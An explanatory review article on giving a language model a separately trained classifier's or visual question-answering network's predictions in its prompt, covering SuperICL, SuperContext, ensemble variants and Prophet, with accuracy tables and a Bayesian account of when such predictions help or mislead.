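# Giving a language model another model's predictions as evidence: when it reduces errors and when it misleads

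## What it means to put another model's predictions in a prompt

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, receives text called a prompt and produces text in response. Its answers depend on what it learned in training and on what the prompt contains, so developers try to improve them by adding material to the prompt, such as instructions, documents or the output of a calculator. Some add the predictions of a second model, trained separately for the task.

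The second model, the predictor, is usually much smaller than the language model and does one job. Its developers collect labelled data, meaning inputs for which people have supplied the right answers, and adjust the predictor until its outputs match those answers as closely as they can. A text classifier, for example, learns to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and a visual question-answering network learns to answer a question about a photograph in a word or two. Fine-tuning means taking a model that already has general training and training it further on labelled data for one task. The language model stays unchanged. Often only the company that sells it can retrain it, which is one reason why Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models*, passed a fine-tuned classifier's labels to the language model through the prompt.

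### A prompt with three guesses in it

Suppose the language model cannot take images. A captioning program gives it a one-line description of a photograph, while the predictor works from the photograph itself. An invented prompt might then run:

```
Answer the question about the photograph. A separate model made the
guesses under "Candidates"; its confidence is in brackets. Use them as
a reference. The right answer may be missing from the list.
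```

Description: A red bus stands at a stop in heavy rain.
Question: What has the driver switched on?
Candidates: wipers (0.74), radio (0.08), heater (0.05)
Answer: wipers

Description: A brown bird with a long bill stands on a mudflat.
Question: What is the bird looking for?
Candidates: worms (0.58), fish (0.23), water (0.07)
Answer:
```

The predictor in this example has a fixed list of possible answers, perhaps several thousand, and gives every one of them a number between 0 and 1. That number is the confidence score. The answers with the highest scores are the top-k predictions, where k is however many the developer chooses to show. Here k is three; Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *Prophet*, show ten, in the same bracketed form. The three scores for the bird add up to 0.88 because the thousands of answers that missed the cut share the rest. (Some predictors score each answer independently,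 and then the total means nothing.)

Such a list can be judged by its hit rate and its calibration. The hit rate is the share of questions for which the right answer appears anywhere among the top-k predictions. A predictor whose first choice is right on 70 questions out of 100 might have a hit rate of 85%, and a language model that only picked from the list could then answer at most 85 correctly. Calibration is how closely the scores in brackets match the share of predictions that are right. If the predictor is well calibrated, about 58% of the predictions with a score near 0.58 are right. A badly calibrated predictor can still rank the answers in a sensible order, but its scores can't be read as the probability that each answer is right.

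The bus question is an in-context example, a solved case that shows the language model what the task looks like. It includes its own candidate list, so it also shows how such a list relates to the right answer. A longer prompt would contain a dozen or more of these examples, ideally with some where the predictor's first choice was wrong.

If the language model completes the prompt with "worms", it has kept the predictor's first choice. Any other answer is an override, whether it comes from further down the list ("fish") or from outside it ("crabs"). Deference means giving the predictor's answer because the predictor gave it. A single "worms" isn't enough to establish deference, since the language model might have given the same answer from the mention of the mudflat alone. The clearest evidence is the language model repeating a wrong prediction when it would have answered correctly without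 it. Deference is harder to identify when the predictor makes a mistake that the language model was itself likely to make. This is a correlated error, and the agreement between the two models can be mistaken for confirmation.

### Predictions and passages

The more familiar way to add evidence to a prompt is retrieval. A search program finds documents related to the question and pastes passages from them above the question. For the bird, a passage might read, "Curlews probe soft mud for worms and small crabs." This sentence contains the fact needed to answer the question. The passage may still be false or about the wrong bird, but the language model can compare it with the description and any other passage, and a human reader can trace it to its source.

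The entry "worms (0.58)" gives only a conclusion and a number. It does not name the species or mention the feature of the photograph that raised the score. It can, however, pass on some of what the classifier learned from training on the task. *Supervised Knowledge Makes Large Language Models Better In-Context Learners* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes its use of a small classifier as similar in spirit to retrieval, but aimed at adapting to a task rather than acquiring knowledge.

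How well a language model can check a bare conclusion depends on the task. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) uses the example of 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. If a faulty calculator returns 138, the last digit shows the error, because 4 × 8 + 5 ends in 7. If it returns 137, the last digit is right, and the model has to redo the sum to find the error. Claims about computer code are even easier to check, as *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) points out. When an analysis tool reports that a function contains a certain safety check, the language model can look at the function in the prompt. In question answering, the prompt often contains nothing to compare a factual claim with. The bird example is close to this case, because "worms" and "crabs" both fit a mudflat and the language model can't see the photograph.

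A passage and another model's prediction both count as evidence, partly because both can reach the language model only as text in the prompt, and neither changes its parameters. The better reason is that evidence is whatever ought to change the odds between possible answers, and a prediction from a source with a decent record ought to do that even when it comes without reasons. Kawada and Kellis accordingly use one term, external evidence, for what tools, search systems, other AI agents and users supply, and they describe how an ideal reasoner would weigh it.

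Their rule is Bayes' rule, which can be illustrated with a simple example. Suppose the predictor's first choice is right 80% of the time whatever the true answer is, and that when the true answer is "fish", a quarter of its mistakes are "worms". It then ranks "worms" first in 80% of the cases where worms are the answer and in 5% of the cases where fish are. Seeing "worms" ranked first should therefore multiply the odds of worms against fish by 80/5, or 16. A reasoner who had thought the two equally likely should now favour worms 16 to 1. One who had good grounds to favour fish 20 to 1 should still favour fish, but only by 20 to 16. The reasoner should therefore combine the prediction with what it knew beforehand, rather than copy or ignore the prediction.

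### Wrong, ungrounded and hallucinated answers

Claims that predictions reduce errors often run together three different faults.

A wrong answer disagrees with the facts. If the bird is after worms, "fish" is wrong, wherever it came from.

Grounding is the degree to which an answer rests on material that supports it. An ungrounded answer lacks support in the supplied material, but it may still be correct. In an example from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024), a language model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a passage about Berlin's nightlife. The answer is true, but the passage does not support it; the model learned the fact in training and cited a passage that also mentions Berlin. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) likewise treats whether a citation supports an answer as separate from whether the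 answer is factually correct.

Correct but ungrounded answers can be common. In *EvidenceRL*, Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026) had language models diagnose heart conditions from hospital records and used a separate model to score whether the record supported the reasoning behind each diagnosis. For one of the diagnosing models, GPT-oss-20B, 24.9% of diagnoses were correct and well supported. Another 26.0% were "lucky guesses", the paper's term for correct diagnoses whose reasoning the record contradicted, according to the scores.

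A hallucination is a statement that neither the facts nor the supplied material supports. If the question under the photograph were "What is the bird's name?", it would have no answer. The language model should say so, and any name it gave instead would be a hallucination.

If the predictor ranks "fish" first, with a score of 0.58, when the correct answer is "worms", and the language model copies "fish", its answer is wrong. But it isn't a hallucination by the definition above, because it is based on evidence in the prompt, however weak. Tamo and colleagues call this a grounded error. The distinction matters because a developer who counts only invented answers could report progress even if the number of wrong answers hasn't changed.

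Researchers often use "hallucination" more loosely than these definitions do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use it for plausible falsehoods that a model produces when it should admit uncertainty, without reference to supplied material. Tamo and colleagues use the word only for wrong answers that the evidence contradicts. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, give two competing criteria. Under the stricter one, an answer is hallucinated if it makes even one claim that the reference answer doesn't support. Under the other, it must make a claim that contradicts the reference or is specific and false. If the reference answer is "worms" and the model correctly replies "worms and small crabs", the reply counts as hallucinated only under the stricter criterion. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free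 Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, concludes from a review of 116 works that researchers need to separately measure faithfulness to a source, factual correctness, informativeness and the share of questions answered.

### Four outcomes and three comparisons

Correctness is the simplest of these to count. The predictor's first choice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, so each question has four possible outcomes. A hypothetical set of 100 questions might divide among them as follows.

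| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's first choice right | 63 kept | 7 spoiled | 70 |
| Predictor's first choice wrong | 9 repaired | 21 left wrong | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The predictor alone gets 70 of the 100 questions right, and the final answers get 72 right. The gain is 2 because the language model repairs 9 wrong predictions and spoils 7 correct ones. The other 84 questions don't affect the gain. This calculation holds for any pair of models. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) applies it to a language model that revises its own first answer.

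The table is useful because very different behavior can produce the same total. A language model that copied the predictor almost everywhere, repaired 2 answers and spoiled none would also reach 72. Researchers who study how people use AI advice split their results in the same way for this reason. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) note that a team's accuracy may rise because people accept good advice more often or because they tell good advice from bad, and that the total cannot show which. The 21 answers in the "left wrong" cell also need to be separated, because only those that copy the predictor's mistake can be deference. Some of the 21 will be overrides that made a different mistake.

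The balance between repaired and spoiled predictions depends on the predictor's accuracy, even if the language model repairs and spoils at the same rates. In the table, it spoils 10% of right predictions and repairs 30% of wrong ones. If the predictor is right on 90 of 100 questions, the language model spoils 9 predictions and repairs 3, so the final score is 84, six below the predictor alone. The score falls even though the repair rate is three times the spoiling rate, because there are so few wrong predictions to repair.

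A fair test needs three scores: the language model alone, the predictor alone, and both together. Beating the predictor is not enough, because the language model might have done better without the predictions. The language model's prompt should be the same with and without the predictions, apart from the candidate lists. Otherwise, a better description or better in-context examples could account for the gain.

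In *Correction and Corruption* (2026), one language model received full worked solutions from another, rather than just its predictions. On 500 arithmetic problems, Mistral scored 34.6% alone and 85.2% with worked solutions from Llama 3.2. Llama alone scored 83.8%, so simply using Llama would have achieved nearly all of the improvement. When Llama received Mistral's solutions, its score fell to 67.4%, because it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones. Similarly, across 106 experiments that Mishra and colleagues cite, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

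Comparing against the language model alone also gives the reliability threshold, the predictor accuracy above which showing predictions makes the language model more accurate. Kawada and Kellis derive it from the language model's accuracy without predictions, its accuracy after a right prediction, and its accuracy after a wrong one. In the table, the last two are 63/70, or 0.90, and 9/30, or 0.30. If the language model alone scores 0.55, the threshold is (0.55 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or about 0.42, so showing predictions that are right 70% of the time raises its accuracy. If the language model alone scores 0.80, the threshold rises to 0.83, and showing the same predictions lowers its accuracy. The calculation assumes that the 0.90 and 0.30 stay the same as the predictor's accuracy changes, which may not hold, since a language model might learn from its in-context examples that a predictor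 is poor.

Researchers disagree about whether predictions usually help or mislead language models in real systems. Yang and colleagues hold that they help, because the predictor has learned the task from labelled data and its predictions can convey some of what it learned. Liu and Gao's results support the view that predictions mislead, because a code-analysis tool's false reports that code was safe lowered language models' detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. By Kawada and Kellis's threshold, either can happen, because the effect depends on both models. In the example above, predictions that are right 70% of the time help a language model that scores 0.55 alone and harm one that scores 0.80.

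## The view that predictions help: trained classifiers know the task

Researchers who favour putting a classifier's predictions in a prompt point out that the prompt can hold only a small part of the training data. In early 2023, about 32 solved examples fit alongside the question, while a benchmark's training set may contain thousands of human-labelled examples. A small classifier can train on all of them, but it makes mistakes that a more capable language model would catch. Adding the classifier's prediction to the prompt gives the language model much of the benefit of the full training set, and the language model can still override the prediction where the text plainly contradicts it.

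Labelled examples often contain information that even a very good reader couldn't work out without them. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) describes a dataset of hateful posts in which one label is "Incitement to Violence". The annotators also gave this label to posts that promote hate groups, though its name doesn't suggest this. Jev, a commercial model that chooses labels from a prompt alone, applied the name literally and gave the label to 85 posts in the test set, compared with the annotators' 150. A classifier trained on the annotators' decisions can learn this convention without anyone writing it down.

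### SuperICL

Xu and colleagues published the first of the two main versions of this idea in May 2023, under the name SuperICL, short for super in-context learning. It has six steps:

1. The developer fine-tunes a small model on the whole training set. Xu and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, a text model with about 356 million parameters.
2. The developer draws examples at random from the same training set, 32 in the main experiments.
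3. The classifier labels each of these examples and attaches a confidence score.
4. Each example goes into the prompt with its text, the classifier's prediction and score, and the right label.
5. The classifier labels the new input, which goes at the end of the prompt with its prediction and score but no right label.
6. The language model gives the final label. If it overrides the classifier, a further prompt can ask it to explain why.

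The examples in step 2 come from the classifier's training data, and classifiers usually do better on such data than on new inputs. The examples may therefore make the classifier look more reliable than it is.

The paper used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model that it calls InstructGPT. It tested the model on GLUE, a collection of datasets for checking whether a model understands English sentences. The two GLUE tasks that matter most here are natural language inference, where the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and paraphrase detection, where it decides whether two sentences mean the same thing.

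In one paraphrase example, the method worked as intended. One news sentence reported that Muhammad would be a witness at a hearing for Malvo, and the other that Malvo would be a witness at a hearing for Muhammad. RoBERTa labeled them equivalent with 0.82 confidence. InstructGPT changed the label, with the explanation that the sentences were about different people. In another example, RoBERTa correctly found a contradiction between "Without the discount, nobody would buy the stock" and "Nobody would buy the stock if there was a discount", but InstructGPT wrongly changed the label to indicate that the second followed from the first.

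The scores for each task are below. The CoLA score is a correlation, on which guessing gets about 0, and the other rows show the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | What the models decide | Language model alone | Classifier alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | Does one sentence follow from another? | 80.80 | 88.68 | 89.31 |
| MNLI, mismatched | The same, for other kinds of text | 82.39 | 89.47 | 89.61 |
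| RTE | The same, with two labels | 86.28 | 87.00 | 87.73 |
| QNLI | Does a passage answer a question? | 80.52 | 94.07 | 94.16 |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 60.05 | 83.09 | 86.03 |
| QQP | Do two online questions ask the same thing? | 81.64 | 92.11 | 92.14 |
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive? | 91.39 | 96.44 | 96.79 |
| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatical? | 60.51 | 64.55 | 64.57 |
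| Plain mean | | 77.95 | 86.93 | 87.54 |

The combination scored highest in every row. However, the averages that Xu and colleagues print (81.32, 88.68 and 89.90) do not match the scores in their columns. The printed averages put the combination 1.22 points above the classifier, but the plain mean of the eight scores is only about 0.6 points higher. By the plain mean, the combination beats the language model by 9.6 points. RoBERTa alone therefore provides nearly all of the method's gain over InstructGPT, at a much lower cost.

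MRPC provides 60% of the summed gain over the classifier. Without it, the average gain on the other seven scores is 0.28 points.

### What lies behind the MRPC result

InstructGPT showed a modest ability to pick out RoBERTa's mistakes on MRPC. The test set has 408 sentence pairs, so the rise from 83.09% to 86.03% means 12 more correct answers. InstructGPT overrode RoBERTa on 12.5% of the pairs, or 51, and was right on 64.71% of those, or 33. Since the task has only two labels, each of the other 18 overrides must have either replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one or produced something that wasn't a label.

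RoBERTa's mistakes were unusually easy to identify, though. Xu and colleagues checked whether InstructGPT was simply reversing every prediction with a confidence below 0.7. It wasn't, because the combination was right on 75.61% of these cases, and always reversing RoBERTa's prediction would have been right on 63.40%. But since the task has two labels, this also means RoBERTa was right on only 36.60% of them, which is worse than chance. A developer could have raised its score by reversing these predictions, without using a language model.

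A better-trained classifier would have left InstructGPT little room to help. In *Improving In-Context Learning with Small Language Model Ensembles*, Mojarradi, McCraith and colleagues (2024) tested a publicly available RoBERTa-large that someone else had fine-tuned for MRPC. It scored 89.71% alone, well above the 86.03% that Xu and colleagues reached with RoBERTa and InstructGPT together. Xu and colleagues report a similar result in their appendix for DeBERTa, a stronger classifier, which scored 90.44% on MRPC alone and 90.93% with InstructGPT, a difference of two sentence pairs. They suggest that the gain shrank because the small and large models were closer in ability, and they expected a more advanced language model to restore it.

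The printed override rate for MNLI is inconsistent with the reported accuracy gain of 0.63 points. If InstructGPT changed only 0.22% of the predictions, about 22 of 9,815, accuracy could have risen by at most 0.22 points, even if every change was a correction.

### Better evidence for a division of labour

Three other results from Xu and colleagues make a stronger case than the GLUE average does.

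The most persuasive evidence comes from a test in 15 languages of XLM-V, a multilingual classifier fine-tuned on English examples of natural language inference. Adding InstructGPT raised its average score from 73.03% to 74.11%, with gains in 14 of the 15 languages. German rose by 5 points and Spanish by 4. The classifier had learned the task from English data, and the language model contributed its knowledge of German and Spanish, as the theory predicts. The exception was Urdu, where InstructGPT scored only 51.18% by itself and lowered the classifier's score from 63.57% to 57.90%.

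The method also beat the simpler approach of averaging InstructGPT's and RoBERTa's probabilities, which scored 73.22% on MNLI and 76.96% on MRPC, both below RoBERTa alone. With RoBERTa's prediction in the prompt, InstructGPT kept most of RoBERTa's answers and changed a few.

The predictions also made InstructGPT's scores much more consistent. Across five random draws of in-context examples, its MRPC score ranged from 60.05% to 73.53% without the predictions and from 84.31% to 87.99% with them. The 60.05% in the table above is the worst of the five draws, so the table makes the gain over the language model look larger than it usually was. When Xu and colleagues kept RoBERTa's predictions on the examples but removed the one for the new input, the MRPC score dropped to 65.69%, so most of the gain came from the prediction for the new input.

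The benefit depends on a competent classifier. On sentences that people had written to fool such models, SuperICL did worse than InstructGPT alone.

### SuperContext and data from other domains

In December 2023 Yang and colleagues published SuperContext, which differs from SuperICL in two ways. Its main version, with ChatGPT, uses no in-context examples. The prompt contains an instruction to use the classifier's prediction "as a reference to aid your judgment", followed by the input, the prediction and the confidence score. The test data also come from different domains than the classifier's training data. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on short film reviews has to classify reviews from Yelp and Amazon.

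This is closer to the problem most developers face, since real inputs seldom look exactly like the training set. It should also favour combining the two models, because a classifier tends to lose accuracy on unfamiliar text, and a language model has been trained on varied enough text to detect some of the resulting mistakes.

The classifier was ELECTRA-large, with 334 million parameters, and the tests covered 15 datasets. ChatGPT averaged 66.67 alone and 72.28 with 16 in-context examples and no predictions. With ELECTRA's predictions, it averaged 80.05, which is 13.4 points higher than ChatGPT alone but only 0.19 higher than ELECTRA alone (79.86).

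About four-fifths of the gain over ChatGPT comes from two of the eight tasks, MNLI and QQP. ChatGPT scored 43.23 on QQP without examples, although the task has only two labels. Sixteen examples raised the score to 74.24, and ELECTRA's predictions raised it to 78.65. ChatGPT could presumably understand two short questions, but it seems to have lacked the annotators' idea of when two questions count as the same, and a few examples conveyed most of that. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) later reported the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, whose QQP score rose from 40.6% to 78.4% with eight examples. Its score on MRPC fell from 69.2% to 64.6%, however, so examples don't always help.

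ChatGPT overrode 3.02% of ELECTRA's predictions, and 57.88% of these changes were corrections. Of every 10,000 predictions, it changed about 302, of which 175 went from wrong to right. Most of the other 127 must have gone from right to wrong, because most of the tasks have two labels. The average hardly moves because the gains and losses nearly cancel out. ChatGPT still had some ability to find ELECTRA's mistakes, since if it had chosen predictions to override at random, about four in five of them would have been right already.

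Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, gave a more mixed result. It averaged 55.92 alone and 73.89 with ELECTRA's predictions, about three points below the 76.84 that ELECTRA averaged alone on this version of the test. With 16 in-context examples as well, the combination reached 79.08, but all of the gain over ELECTRA came from MRPC, where the score rose from 37.59 to 54.63. The combination did very slightly worse than ELECTRA on the remaining tasks taken together. ELECTRA's MRPC score is very low for a two-label task, so the language model again seems to have corrected for a classifier that had failed.

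Yang and colleagues report that Llama 2 overrode only 0.50% of predictions and that 52.13% of those changes were corrections. If the MRPC scores are accuracies, that rate is too low to explain a 17-point rise on two of 15 similar-sized datasets, which would require overriding at least 2% of all predictions. The 0.50% figure may come from a different run.

### Several classifiers at once

If one trained classifier helps, several might help more, since their disagreements would help the language model identify the inputs that need closer attention. Mojarradi and colleagues tested this in October 2024 with a method they called Ensemble SuperICL, which gave Llama 3 8B predictions from up to five ready-made classifiers from a public library. They also compared it with a simple majority vote among the classifiers, a baseline that Xu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues had not needed.

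| Task | Language model alone | One classifier in the prompt | Majority vote, no language model | Several classifiers in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.15 | 96.56 | 96.67 | 97.13 |
| MRPC | 75.25 | 89.22 | 90.69 | 91.42 |
| MNLI | 71.24 | 87.45 | 91.39 | 91.27 |
| CoLA | 55.43 | 67.21 | 65.64 | 70.36 |
| Medical questions | 79.43 | 82.71 | 68.14 | 84.29 |

Counting votes was about as good on the first three tasks. The 0.73-point advantage on MRPC amounts to three sentence pairs, and the advantage on SST-2 to four reviews. The last column also shows the best setting for each task from more than 500 experiments, chosen by its score on the same test questions, which inflates small differences. The CoLA result is more reliable because Llama 3 with RoBERTa and ELECTRA scored between 69.34 and 70.36 whatever the number of in-context examples, always above the 67.43 of ELECTRA,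 the best single classifier.

The full results also show the one-classifier method scoring up to ten points below the classifier alone. RoBERTa scored 88.68% on MNLI by itself. Llama 3, with RoBERTa's predictions in its prompt, scored 86.71% without in-context examples and 78.59% with 32 of them. Xu and colleagues had tested SuperICL on the same task with the same type of classifier but a different language model, and had called it a reliable choice that would not compromise the classifier's performance.

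On the medical questions, even a classifier that was usually wrong could help Llama 3. The task was to decide whether each of 700 exam questions belonged to dentistry or surgery, with help from classifiers trained on natural language inference, not medicine. One of them, ELECTRA, was right only 29.86% of the time. Without in-context examples, its predictions lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 70.29% to 57.00%. With eight or more examples, Llama 3 did better with ELECTRA's predictions than without them, by up to five percentage points. This fits the Bayesian account of evidence, because on a two-way question a predictor that is wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, provided the reader knows to reverse it. The in-context examples gave Llama 3 a chance to learn to reverse ELECTRA's predictions.

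### Whether classifiers still know more than language models

The language models in these experiments are several generations old. If current models can match trained classifiers from a prompt alone, a classifier's prediction adds little.

One part of the original argument is out of date, because a prompt can now hold thousands of labelled examples. *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (2025) fits 3,000 into one prompt for a task that sorts questions into 50 types. But a model doesn't necessarily learn from thousands of examples in a prompt as it would from training on them. In *AdapShot* (2026), the open model Qwen2.5-7B scored highest on QNLI with 256 examples, at 78%, and its score slowly declined as more were added. RoBERTa had scored 94% on that task in the SuperICL experiments. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that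 three examples in a prompt could match training on 5,000. However, the model kept improving with further training but got worse with further examples in the prompt, dropping sharply beyond 900. These were fairly small open models, and the largest current models may make better use of long prompts.

Direct comparisons from 2026 mostly favour the classifiers, with some important exceptions. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026) compared models on 1,752 health claims, labelled by whether the evidence supports, contradicts or doesn't address them. It used macro-F1, which penalises missed cases and false alarms for each label and gives the labels equal weight. A perfect score is 1. BioBERT, a small classifier built for biomedical text, scored 0.560 after training on the claims. The best fine-tuned language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.483, and the best language model without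 fine-tuning or retrieval scored 0.450.

That comparison was not quite even, because Deka and Singh trained the language models on claims with reference evidence but tested them on claims alone. The language models also had to write out evidence and an explanation, while BioBERT only chose a label. The extra writing probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because three language models that gave only a label averaged 0.331, against 0.547 for nine classifiers. When both groups could read the reference evidence, the language models averaged 0.648 and the classifiers 0.692, so most of the classifiers' advantage disappeared. When classifiers see only the claim, they may be relying on patterns in how such claims are worded.

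Huynh and Pham (2026) found something similar in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, where they asked models to sort Reddit posts by the mental-health forum they came from. On the anxiety posts, Claude Sonnet 5 scored an F1 of 0.846 and GPT-5.6-luna 0.806, both without training on the task. MentalBERT, a small fine-tuned classifier, scored 0.831. But 69.3% of the anxiety posts contain the word "anxiety" or a closely related word. After Huynh and Pham deleted the names of conditions from all posts, MentalBERT fell to 0.702 and GPT-5.6-luna only to 0.720. Classifiers partly learn shortcuts that work on their training dataset and may fail elsewhere. This is a serious limitation for SuperContext, which is meant to carry a classifier's knowledge into new domains.

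In the broadest comparison, Šuppa and Kopčan took 46 test sets from 23 published papers and replaced each paper's own predictor with Jev, using only a prompt. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 test sets: all 8 where that method had not trained on the paper's labelled data, and 4 of the 38 where it had. In 18 of the 34 cases where Jev fell short, Šuppa and Kopčan traced the main cause to a labelling convention that the label's name leaves out. Models from three other companies fell short on the same kinds of task. Šuppa and Kopčan deliberately included many hard cases, so 12 in 46 isn't a general success rate, but the contrast between methods trained on labelled data and those that weren't supports the claim that models still learn something from such data that they don't get from a prompt.

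Other methods may use those data better than a small classifier does. Šuppa and Kopčan also gave several methods the same 500 training examples and measured how much of the gap between Jev and the published method each one closed. Small fine-tuned classifiers closed a median of 59%. Searching for better-worded questions for Jev and fitting a simple statistical model to its answers closed 72%. Fine-tuning an open language model, Qwen3.8-27B, closed 97% and took about an hour on a single high-end chip. The original case for SuperICL was based on the assumption that only the company that made a language model could train it. A developer who can fine-tune an open model of this quality has less reason to pass a small classifier's predictions to a closed one.

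*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) found that small fine-tuned classifiers matched and often beat GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost and delay. Sending every prediction on to a language model gives up those savings.

### A recent use in credit scoring

In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) used the same method to have Claude Sonnet 5 predict which credit-card clients would default, based on their repayment records. The predictions given to Claude came from a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. The forest had trained on 24,000 clients, while Claude saw 12 solved examples. To avoid the flaw in SuperICL's second step, Datta and Prahallad used, for each example, only the votes of trees that had not trained on that client.

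Telling Claude to act like a trained random forest made no significant difference, and neither did listing the features that mattered most to the real forest. Giving Claude the forest's prediction for each client improved its results significantly. The main measure was the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, which is 0.5 for guessing. Claude scored 0.719 alone and 0.782 with the forest's prediction and a shorter list of features. Apparently, an instruction to imitate a classifier can't replace what the classifier learned from 24,000 cases.

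The forest alone scored 0.790, so the language model again did not improve that measure. It did catch 49% of the defaulters, compared with the forest's 37%, and had a higher F1, at 0.524 compared with 0.479. But Claude had already reached an F1 of 0.529 with the shorter feature list and no prediction from the forest. When Datta and Prahallad trained the forest to give more weight to defaulters, a standard adjustment that needs no extra resources, it reached 0.538 alone on a larger test set. Predictions from three classifiers worked no better than the forest's alone, because all three had learned much the same thing.

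They also tried the reverse, but giving Claude's predictions to the forest didn't change the forest's accuracy. Both models used the same columns of numbers, and Claude had found nothing that the forest had missed. A language model can add more when it has information that the predictor lacks. In *AI-Driven Prediction of Cancer Pain Episodes* (2025), a trained model used structured hospital data and a language model read the doctors' notes. For pain in the next 48 hours, the trained model caught 83.0% of episodes, the language model with retrieval 85.1%, and the two together 93.6%, with only a slight rise in false alarms over the trained model alone.

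## Lists of candidate answers in knowledge-based question answering

For questions about photographs, a predictor and a language model each have information that the other lacks. Yu and colleagues give the example of a picture of a city square with the question "what fruit comes from these trees". A visual question-answering network can detect the trees but may have little information about fruit. GPT-3, a text-only language model from OpenAI, has a lot of information about fruit but receives only a caption, and a caption such as "a group of people walk in a city square" doesn't mention the trees.

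A list of candidates can help more here than a single label. A language model that rejects "positive" in sentiment classification is left with "negative", but one that rejects the network's first choice of fruit still has dozens to choose from, and the rest of the list narrows them down. The right answer may be second or fifth on the list, and the language model can use its own knowledge to pick it. Candidates can also be more informative together than separately. If the list were "coconut, date, banana", a reader could guess that the trees look like palms, and then consider which palms people plant in city squares.

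### How Prophet builds its prompt

Prophet, which Yu's group first published in March 2023, gives GPT-3 such a list. Its main test was OK-VQA (Outside Knowledge Visual Question Answering), a set of about 14,000 questions about everyday photographs that require knowledge the photographs don't show. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of such tests, gives the example "Why are people wearing helmets?", which requires a model to recognise a helmet and know something about cycling safety.

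Ten people answered each OK-VQA question, and their answers average 1.3 words, according to *Knowledge Acquisition Disentanglement for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2024). A system's answer earns full credit if at least three of the ten gave it, two-thirds if two did and one-third if one did. Accuracy is the average credit across all questions.

Prophet works in six steps:

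1. The developer trains the predictor, a network called MCAN, first on general questions about images and then on the 9,000 training questions of OK-VQA. It has a fixed vocabulary of 4,477 answers.
2. For a new photograph and question, the network combines the two into one list of numbers, the fused feature, and computes from it a confidence score for every answer in the vocabulary. Prophet keeps the ten answers with the highest scores.
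3. Prophet compares the new question's fused feature with those of all the training questions and takes the 16 most similar as in-context examples. Questions with similar fused features tend to have similar answers.
4. A captioning program describes the photograph in a sentence.
5. Prophet writes the prompt. Each example has a caption, a question, a candidate list and the right answer. The new question comes last, with the answer left blank.
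6. GPT-3 answers five times, each time with a different 16 examples, and the most common answer wins.

In symbols, if s_j is the score of answer w_j and the vocabulary has S answers, step 2 selects

```
I = argTopK s_j,  for j = 1, 2, ..., S
C = {(w_j, s_j) : j in I}
```

where argTopK returns the positions of the K highest scores. Here S is 4,477 and K is 10. The candidate set C then becomes a single line of the prompt:

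```
Candidates: w_1(s_1), w_2(s_2), ..., w_10(s_10)
```

MCAN scores each answer independently, so more than one can score high. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, "motorcross" scores 0.94 and "motocross" 0.79. Prophet also works with predictors that have no fixed answer vocabulary and generate answers word by word. For these, it uses beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the ten most probable.

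GPT-3 can give an answer that isn't among the candidates, and the instruction at the top of the prompt includes a warning that the right answer may be missing from the list.

### How much the list adds

Yu and colleagues changed only the number of candidates in the prompt. The hit rate in the table also uses partial credit, so it is the accuracy a model would reach if it always picked the best candidate on the list.

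| Candidates shown | Accuracy of the final answers | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.63 | – |
| 1 | 56.04 | 53.04 |
| 5 | 60.17 | 75.20 |
| 10 | 60.84 | 79.83 |

The predictor alone scores 53.04%, the hit rate for one candidate. The combination with ten candidates is therefore 7.8 points better than the predictor and 11.2 points better than GPT-3 without candidates. In SuperICL and SuperContext, adding the language model improved on the classifier's average by less than a point. The larger gain fits the idea that the two models have to know different things. (The 49.63% isn't quite GPT-3 on its own, because the predictor still chose the in-context examples.)

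The first candidate raises GPT-3's accuracy by 6.4 points, the next four add 4.1, and the last five add 0.7. GPT-3 uses only a small part of what the longer list offers. Going from one candidate to five raises the hit rate (the share of questions whose list includes the correct answer) by 22 points, but accuracy rises by only about a fifth as much. With ten candidates, a system that always picked the correct answer when it was listed would score 19 points higher than GPT-3.

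The candidates also convey much of what the photograph shows. When Yu and colleagues removed the captions, GPT-3 had no other description of the photograph, yet accuracy fell only to 58.27%. Removing the confidence scores had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 55.46%. Removing the opening instruction made almost no difference, because the examples already showed GPT-3 what to do.

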